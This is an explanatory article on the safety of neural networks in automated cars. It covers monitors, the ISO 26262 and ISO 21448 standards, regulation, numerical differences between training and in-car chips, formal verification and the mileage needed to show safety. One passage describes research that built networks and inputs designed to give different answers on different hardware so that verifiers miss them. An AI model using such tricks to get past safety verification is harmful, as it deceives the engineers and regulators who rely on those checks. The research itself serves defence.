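A monitor for a road car also needs its own trustworthy perception. If it relies on the network's list of objects, it will miss any pedestrian the network missed. Nesti and colleagues avoided this problem by using lidar, which measures distance directly and needs no neural network. Cars without lidar or radar, such as Tesla's, cannot do this, because estimating distance from cameras for a whole street scene generally takes a neural network.

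Even with lidar, the monitor needs a rule for when to brake. At 20 km/h a car can stop within a few metres, so braking for any solid object in that space is rarely a mistake. At 100 km/h the stopping distance is about 50 metres, which may contain spray, a plastic bag, a road sign beyond a bend or a car waiting at a junction. Stopping for all of them would cause rear-end collisions. If engineers add software to tell these cases apart and predict who will move into the lane, the monitor becomes nearly as complex as the network it checks. Nesti and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem with the rover, and deliberately made the zones at its sides small to avoid needless stops.

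The objection limits what a monitor can do, but a monitor is still useful because it only has to detect when the car is about to hit something solid, which radar or lidar can measure directly. The shuttles with separate radar and sonar braking do this at up to 20 miles per hour. In faster cars, a simple monitor can reduce the force of many collisions, but it can't meet the whole ASIL D requirement by itself.

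### When the chip works and the network is wrong

Under ISO 26262, it is not a malfunction if a network running on a fault-free chip overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat. The standard's scope, which BSI, the British standards body, reproduces in its catalogue, excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. NHTSA's lane-centring study also excludes perception failures not caused by faulty electronics.

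ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that come from the limits of a system working as designed or from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for conditions that trigger these hazards, change the system or restrict where it may drive, and then test for conditions they had missed. The standard has no equivalent of the ASIL levels or FIT limits because there are no tabulated failure rates for unusual scenes.

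Some sensor problems don't fit under a single safety standard. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a radar amplifier that loses strength or a crashed camera program under ISO 26262, and fog or dirt on the radar cover under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture in belongs under both, since the crack is a fault and the mist behind it is a condition the camera can't handle. An ageing camera that slowly shifts out of position could fall under either.

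A neural network behind a strong monitor may not get proper scrutiny, because it can be rated QM (quality management) under ISO 26262, a rating that requires no special safety work. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* argues that engineers should still assess such components under ISO 21448, because they can cause hazards without malfunctioning.

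Neither standard was written with trained networks in mind. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to trace each requirement to a piece of code, but a network's behaviour comes from its training data. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from 2024, adapts both standards to AI components. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes it as a framework for building convincing safety claims about AI-based systems in the vehicle. Manufacturers have to argue, for example, that the training and test data cover the situations the car will meet, and how convincing that argument is remains a matter of judgement.

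### What the law requires

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Governments regulate the car as a whole, and their rules affect the onboard computer mostly through requirements for safe stops, software updates and audits.

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must bring the car to a stop, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The computer therefore has to keep working for that time, although the stop may begin at once after a severe failure. Assessors competent in ISO 26262 and SOTIF must also audit the manufacturer's safety documents, which makes both standards hard to avoid in practice. UN Regulations 155 and 156 add requirements for cybersecurity and the control of software updates. The global regulations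 of June 2026 go beyond lane keeping.

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and requires them to detect their own faults and reach a safe stop. A footnote gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, from all causes. If dangerous hardware failures occurred at the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour and each killed one person, a single hazard would account for a tenth of that target.

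In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, without prior government approval. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA's lane-centring study follows ISO 26262, but it is research and does not bind carmakers.

China recommends its own versions of the ISO standards but does not require them. Since January 2026, however, new vehicle types have had to meet national standards for cybersecurity (GB 44495-2024) and software updates (GB 44496-2024), and those with automated driving systems also need a data recorder (GB 44497-2024). A recorder could help investigators find out whether a crash followed a chip failure or a neural network error, if it stores the computer's fault messages as well as the car's movements.

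## Does a tested network behave the same on the car's chip, and can anyone prove it?

A network usually computes nearly the same outputs on the car's chip as on the machines where engineers trained and tested it. A small difference can still change a decision when the network scores two options almost equally. No tool can yet prove that a network as large as a driving model behaves safely on either kind of hardware, so carmakers rely on tests, checks of the software that converts the network for the chip, and miles driven.

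### From the training computer to the car

Engineers train a driving network with 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers. They then convert it for the car in several steps, and each step can change the results.

A compiler first rewrites the calculation to make it faster. *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations* (Louloudakis, 2025) gives constant folding and operator fusion as examples. Constant folding calculates in advance any part that does not depend on the input, and operator fusion merges successive steps into one.

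Many networks, for example, multiply the output of a convolution by a fixed scale factor. The compiler can multiply the weights by that factor beforehand and drop the separate step. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but a processor rounds after each operation. With two significant digits, a weight of 0.27, an input of 6 and a scale factor of 1.7, the two versions give:

- separate steps: 0.27 × 6 = 1.62, rounded to 1.6, and 1.6 × 1.7 = 2.72, rounded to 2.7
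- fused: 0.27 × 1.7 = 0.459, rounded to 0.46, and 0.46 × 6 = 2.76, rounded to 2.8

The exact answer is 2.754. Real number formats keep more digits, so their errors are much smaller.

The order of additions matters for the same reason. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but only every second one just above that. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rounding rule returns it to 2²⁴. Adding from left to right therefore gives

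(2²⁴ + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216,

while adding the two ones first gives

2²⁴ + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218.

A CPU core with vector instructions keeps several partial sums and combines them at the end, while a GPU divides the same sum among many threads. Their results can differ in the last digits even though neither processor is faulty.

Quantisation causes larger changes. Suppose the software reports a pedestrian when the network's score is above 0.50, and the score is 0.504. If the chip stores scores in steps of 0.01, it rounds this to 0.50, so the software no longer reports the pedestrian. The same happens to every score between 0.500 and 0.505. Engineers can lower the threshold to 0.495, but then scores just below 0.500 also pass, causing some false detections. A smaller step would reduce the rounding error, but 8 bits provide only 256 levels, so it would also shrink the range of values the format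 can hold.

A numerical difference is harmless when the network's leading answer has a wide margin, and becomes visible only when it changes which answer leads. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes this point about medical images. In traffic, narrow margins are likely for distant, partly hidden or poorly lit objects.

### How often the outputs differ

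In 2023, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran the same trained image classifiers on the same inputs on 75 hardware platforms (*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*). One network produced up to 26 different sets of output scores for a single input. The predicted label rarely changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the differences.

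On CPUs, outputs differed between platforms because the width of the vector instructions and the number of cores change the order of additions. Each CPU platform gave the same result every time. On GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same machine. When the software starts, it times several convolution algorithms and keeps the fastest for each layer, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer can change the choice. On one Nvidia GPU, 33 runs with the same input gave four different outputs. The software was a 2021 version of TensorFlow, so the exact counts are out of date, but the causes remain. A carmaker can avoid the GPU problem by fixing the algorithm for each layer before the car leaves the factory.

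Language models deviate in the same way. According to *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), the small errors accumulate over billions of weights, so the same model can give different scores on different systems, though the text it produces usually looks the same.

Quantisation has a much larger effect on a model that outputs a path. In *ASENA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a robot-navigation model with four billion weights. The original used 16-bit numbers. For the robot's Jetson AGX Thor board, they quantised the language model to 8-bit floating-point numbers. The model takes up to eight camera frames and an instruction, and outputs up to eight waypoints, each with a position and a heading.

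On 256 inputs, the quantised model chose the same first waypoint in 91% of cases and the same whole path in 83%. When Cheng and colleagues also stored the image encoder in 8 bits, the share of identical paths fell to 75%.

These figures measure agreement with the original model, not driving skill. The model chooses each coordinate from a fixed set of values, so two paths count as different even if only one waypoint moves to the neighbouring value. It also writes its waypoints in order, so one changed value can alter all the later ones. Cheng and colleagues do not report how far apart the paths were or whether the quantised version reached its goals less often. Averages can instead hide important changes, because a model such as FlashDrive can keep the same average path error after quantisation and still choose differently in a few dangerous scenes.

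Zou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel*, tested the conversion software for automated driving. They modified parts of perception networks from the driving systems Apollo and Autoware and assembled them into new networks. They ran each new network on recorded street scenes with both the training software and the software that runs in the car, and reported a bug if any output differed between the two by more than 0.1.

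In six hours, the tool built 512 networks that could run in Apollo. It found 16 crashes. In 21 cases, about one in 25 networks, the two programs disagreed or one produced an invalid number. In Autoware it found nine crashes and 16 such cases. One crash occurred because the optimiser had discarded data that a later step still needed.

These rates are probably higher than those in production cars. Zou and colleagues deliberately modified the networks to expose bugs, while a carmaker converts a few networks and tests each one many times. But the researchers ran the in-car software on a workstation GPU, so they could not find errors that occur only on a car's chip.

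### What a proof consists of

A test covers only the inputs that engineers try, whereas formal verification mathematically proves a statement about every input in a region. The statement is called the property, such as "the pedestrian's score stays above zero". The input region is often all pictures in which every pixel differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount. A bound is a calculated limit on the network's output for the whole region. If the lower bound on the pedestrian's score is above zero, the property holds.

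Take a network with two inputs, a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. It calculates

score = max(0, a − b) + max(0, a + b) − 0.7.

The first term is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the second is at least 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the score is at least 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.1. This bound doesn't prove that the score is positive, but it is too pessimistic because it uses b = 0.3 in the first term and b = 0.1 in the second. The two b's cancel, so the true minimum is 2 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1.

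A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the region. The bound here is 0.1 minus the width of b's range, which is 0.2. If the verifier splits that range into four equal pieces, the bound is 0.05 in each piece, so the property holds everywhere. The best current tools combine this kind of splitting with more refined bounds. They usually split on the state of individual neurons, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional neuron.

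### Proofs that fail on real hardware

A verifier is sound if every property it declares proven is true. Most verifiers analyse an ideal network that calculates with real numbers, but the network in the car rounds its results.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for misclassified images that a verifier had wrongly ruled out. They trained two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs, and chose 32 test images for each. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just declare it safe. Among the nearby images that the verifier had declared safe, they then found one that the network nearly misclassified. They altered its pixels in tiny random steps, keeping each step that brought the network closer to a mistake. They tested five implementations of convolution this way, for a total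 of 320 cases, and found an image in the supposedly safe region that the network misclassified in 82 of them.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures around unaltered test images, so the problem isn't limited to carefully dimmed images that might never appear on the road. Even a rare exception also refutes a proof that there are none. The results of Schlögl and colleagues are more relevant to everyday driving, and they suggest that rounding alone seldom changes an answer.

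Deliberate attacks are a greater concern. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that give different answers depending on where they run. One method uses a neuron that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and one of these results makes the rest of the network give wrong answers. Such a network classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly in one format and 0.1% in the other. All ten verifier set-ups in the study missed this behaviour, as well as one that depended on the order of additions.

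An attacker can also change the input instead of the network. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes specially made pictures that the same network may label "cat" when it uses Intel's mathematics library and "dog" when it uses Nvidia's.

Szász and colleagues conclude that a proof can cover the network as it runs on the chip if the verifier uses the chip's number format, rounding rule and order of operations. Matching all three is very hard for a GPU that chooses its algorithms at run time, but more realistic for an accelerator with a fixed schedule, such as Waymo's carTPU.

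### Exact proofs for integer networks

Integer arithmetic removes much of the problem. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order unless the total overflows, so a network that uses only 8-bit integers can give identical results on different chips. The chips must also use the same rule when they scale the totals back to 8 bits, because one rule may round 2.5 to 2 and another to 3. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks as one way to make the verifier's calculation match the chip's.

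But an exact proof about an integer network is harder to find. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. For an ideal network with real numbers, the same problem is in NP, an easier class in which a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample.

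The theorem covers number formats of any width. If the format is fixed at 8 bits, a computer can check a counterexample by running the network once, so in theory the problem is no harder than NP. It is still difficult in practice. Verifiers for real-number networks rely on the common function max(0, x) consisting of two straight lines. In 8-bit integers the function becomes a staircase with up to 256 levels, and an exact method has to account for every step. Henzinger and colleagues made exact verification up to a thousand times faster, but their tests used small image classifiers.

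Driving networks also rarely use integers alone. FlashDrive and XPeng's software both mix number formats, and a softmax needs exponentials. A proof about such a network would have to handle integer and floating-point arithmetic together.

### Verified networks and driving models

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which thirteen tools took part. The table compares some of the test networks with two driving models.

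| Network | Task | Weights | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | Labelling small pictures | up to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | Distance to a car ahead | up to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Labelling photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |
| XPeng's model | Driving | 650 million | 28 camera frames |
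| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving | 10 billion | 16 camera frames |

XPeng's model has about five times as many weights as VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, and Alpamayo 1.5 has about 70 times as many. These ratios understate the difficulty, because the VGGNet16 tests start with changes to a single pixel and convolutions are easier to analyse than attention. The competition's vision transformers are closer in design to a driving model, but Alpamayo 1.5 has about 130,000 times as many weights as the larger of them. These transformers are also simplified, with only two or three layers and an easier normalisation step.

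Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems. On a harder set of 60 problems, with networks that engineers had trained specifically to be provable, the best tool solved 63%. The tools also make mistakes. The winner solved 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition and got one wrong. A weaker tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample.

The competition does not test proofs on driving hardware either. The organisers check each proposed counterexample by running the network on a CPU with one fixed version of a standard program. They added this rule because the results of borderline cases can change with the numerical details of the run.

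A larger obstacle is deciding what to prove, because nobody has a formula for "every picture that contains a pedestrian". Engineers can define "every picture within 1/255 of this one", but putting the pedestrian in a different coat changes the pixels by far more than that.

The distance-estimation test is meant to avoid this problem. A generator network turns a distance and four random numbers into a small picture of a road with a car ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier proves a statement about every picture the generator can make from a given range of distances and random numbers. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. But the proofs cover only generated pictures of 64 × 64 pixels or smaller, and they show little about real streets unless the generator reproduces those streets faithfully.

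### Tests on simulators and car computers

Even without a proof, engineers can check that the car's version of a network matches the one they tested. A bit-exact simulator reproduces every number the accelerator would calculate, including rounding and overflow, so engineers can test on ordinary servers and get the same outputs as the car.

Simulation is practical for an integer accelerator with a fixed schedule, but slow. A CPU core running at its peak rate takes 0.2 seconds to simulate the example layer on Tesla's 2019 chip. With 100 layers of that size, one frame takes 20 seconds, and a million frames take 1,000 cores about five and a half hours. A simulator can also be wrong about the chip in the same way as the compiler, and it usually doesn't model late results or faulty circuits.

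So engineers also replay recorded drives through real car computers in a laboratory and compare the outputs with the reference. This tests the network with the actual compiler, device drivers and timing. At ten frames a second, one computer takes about 28 hours to process a million frames.

If all n frames match, the true mismatch rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no mismatch in n independent frames is about exp(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. A million matching frames therefore can't rule out one mismatch in 333,000, or one every nine hours of driving. With the 256 inputs in the robot test, even perfect agreement would not have ruled out mismatches in 1.2% of cases.

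Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, so a million of them provide less evidence than a million separate scenes. A replay cannot show the effects of a different decision either, because the recording stays the same even if the new version would have braked earlier.

Replay is also useful after a crash. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), a blog post about Android's software for neural networks, notes that engineers must track every software driver version to replay a car's decisions exactly. If a data recorder stores the pictures but not the software versions, investigators may replay the crash with a slightly different network from the one that was driving.

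### Qualifying the compiler

Under ISO 26262, carmakers also have to assess their software tools. They consider whether an error in a tool could introduce a fault into the car and how likely later checks are to catch the fault. If a fault is possible and the checks are weak, they have to qualify the tool, for example by testing it systematically or by showing that its makers followed a suitable development process.

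Engineers have long qualified compilers for ordinary programming languages, whose rules change slowly. Compilers for neural networks are harder to qualify, because developers keep adding new operations and optimisations, and a qualification applies only to the version that engineers examined. Engineers also can't define a correct result exactly, since the compiled network's output may legitimately differ from the original's in the last digits. They have to choose a tolerance, such as the 0.1 that Zou and colleagues took from Apollo and Autoware, and a real bug can change the output by less than that.

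*Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 reports of silent errors in software that runs language models, which indicate what such tests should look for. About 19% of the errors came purely from limited numerical precision, and the rest from mistakes in the framework, the model's code or the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. The most common symptom, in 44% of cases, was text that looked normal but scored worse on standard tests. This software runs mainly in data centres, but a driving model that writes text needs something similar.

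Qualifying the compiler complements testing its output. Tests on the car's chip can catch a compiler error that affects many frames, while qualification is more useful for errors that only unusual inputs trigger.

### How many miles are enough?

Road statistics measure the safety of the whole car, including the effects of any errors in the network, the compiler and the chip. Their weakness is that serious crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

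American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. If automated cars had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be

exp(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n).

To claim with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, the cars have to drive so far without a death that this chance falls to 5%:

n = ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required if there are no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

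Waymo is the first company to approach the lowest of these figures without a driver. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Injury crashes are dozens of times as common as fatal ones, so the same distance gives much stronger evidence about injury crashes than about deaths. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles at the 2016 rate, so even zero deaths would only just support the claim that Waymo is no worse.

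Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it used. Crash rates vary with the city, the type of road and the time of day, and people don't report every minor crash. Moderate errors of this kind would probably not reverse an 82% difference.

### Do the miles count for the next version?

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same for all 275 million miles, but developers change the network every few weeks or months and the computer every few years. Waymo's record through June 2026 probably includes many miles driven before it introduced its newest computer, which has the custom sensor chip.

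Under a strict reading, the mile count restarts at zero with every change. To drive 275 million miles in one month, a company would need about 15,000 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Tesla's 3.5 million cars with the 2019 computer could do it in just over three days if each drove one hour a day at that speed. But their drivers supervise the system, so those miles measure the safety of the car and driver together.

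The strict reading leaves out what engineers know about the change. If they move an integer network to a new chip and the outputs match bit for bit, the test miles from the old chip are still evidence of how well the network drives. They are weaker evidence about the new chip's timing and faults, which engineers have to assess separately. A new compiler that changes only the last digits of the outputs is nearly as easy to deal with, provided that engineers examine the scenes where the decision changed.

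Retraining can change every weight in a network. Engineers can compare the new network's paths with the old one's on recorded drives, but the dangerous differences may be too rare to appear. At 25 miles per hour and ten paths a second, a car plans 1,440 paths per mile, so the human rate of one death per 92 million miles is one death in about 130 billion paths. Choosing difficult scenes makes the comparison far more useful than random frames do, but it covers only the difficulties that engineers thought of.

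After a network is retrained, the miles driven by earlier versions are mainly evidence of how reliably the developer produces safe networks. If 30 successive versions have driven safely, the same 3/n rule suggests that at most about one release in ten is bad. That is some reassurance about the next release, but not enough to justify sending it to every car at once.

Developers can limit the harm by giving a new version to a small part of the fleet first. This quickly reveals a version that often brakes for no reason or hits parked cars, but not a modest rise in deaths. A version twice as deadly as human drivers would cause one death per 46 million miles on average, and 100 cars driving day and night would take two years to cover that distance.
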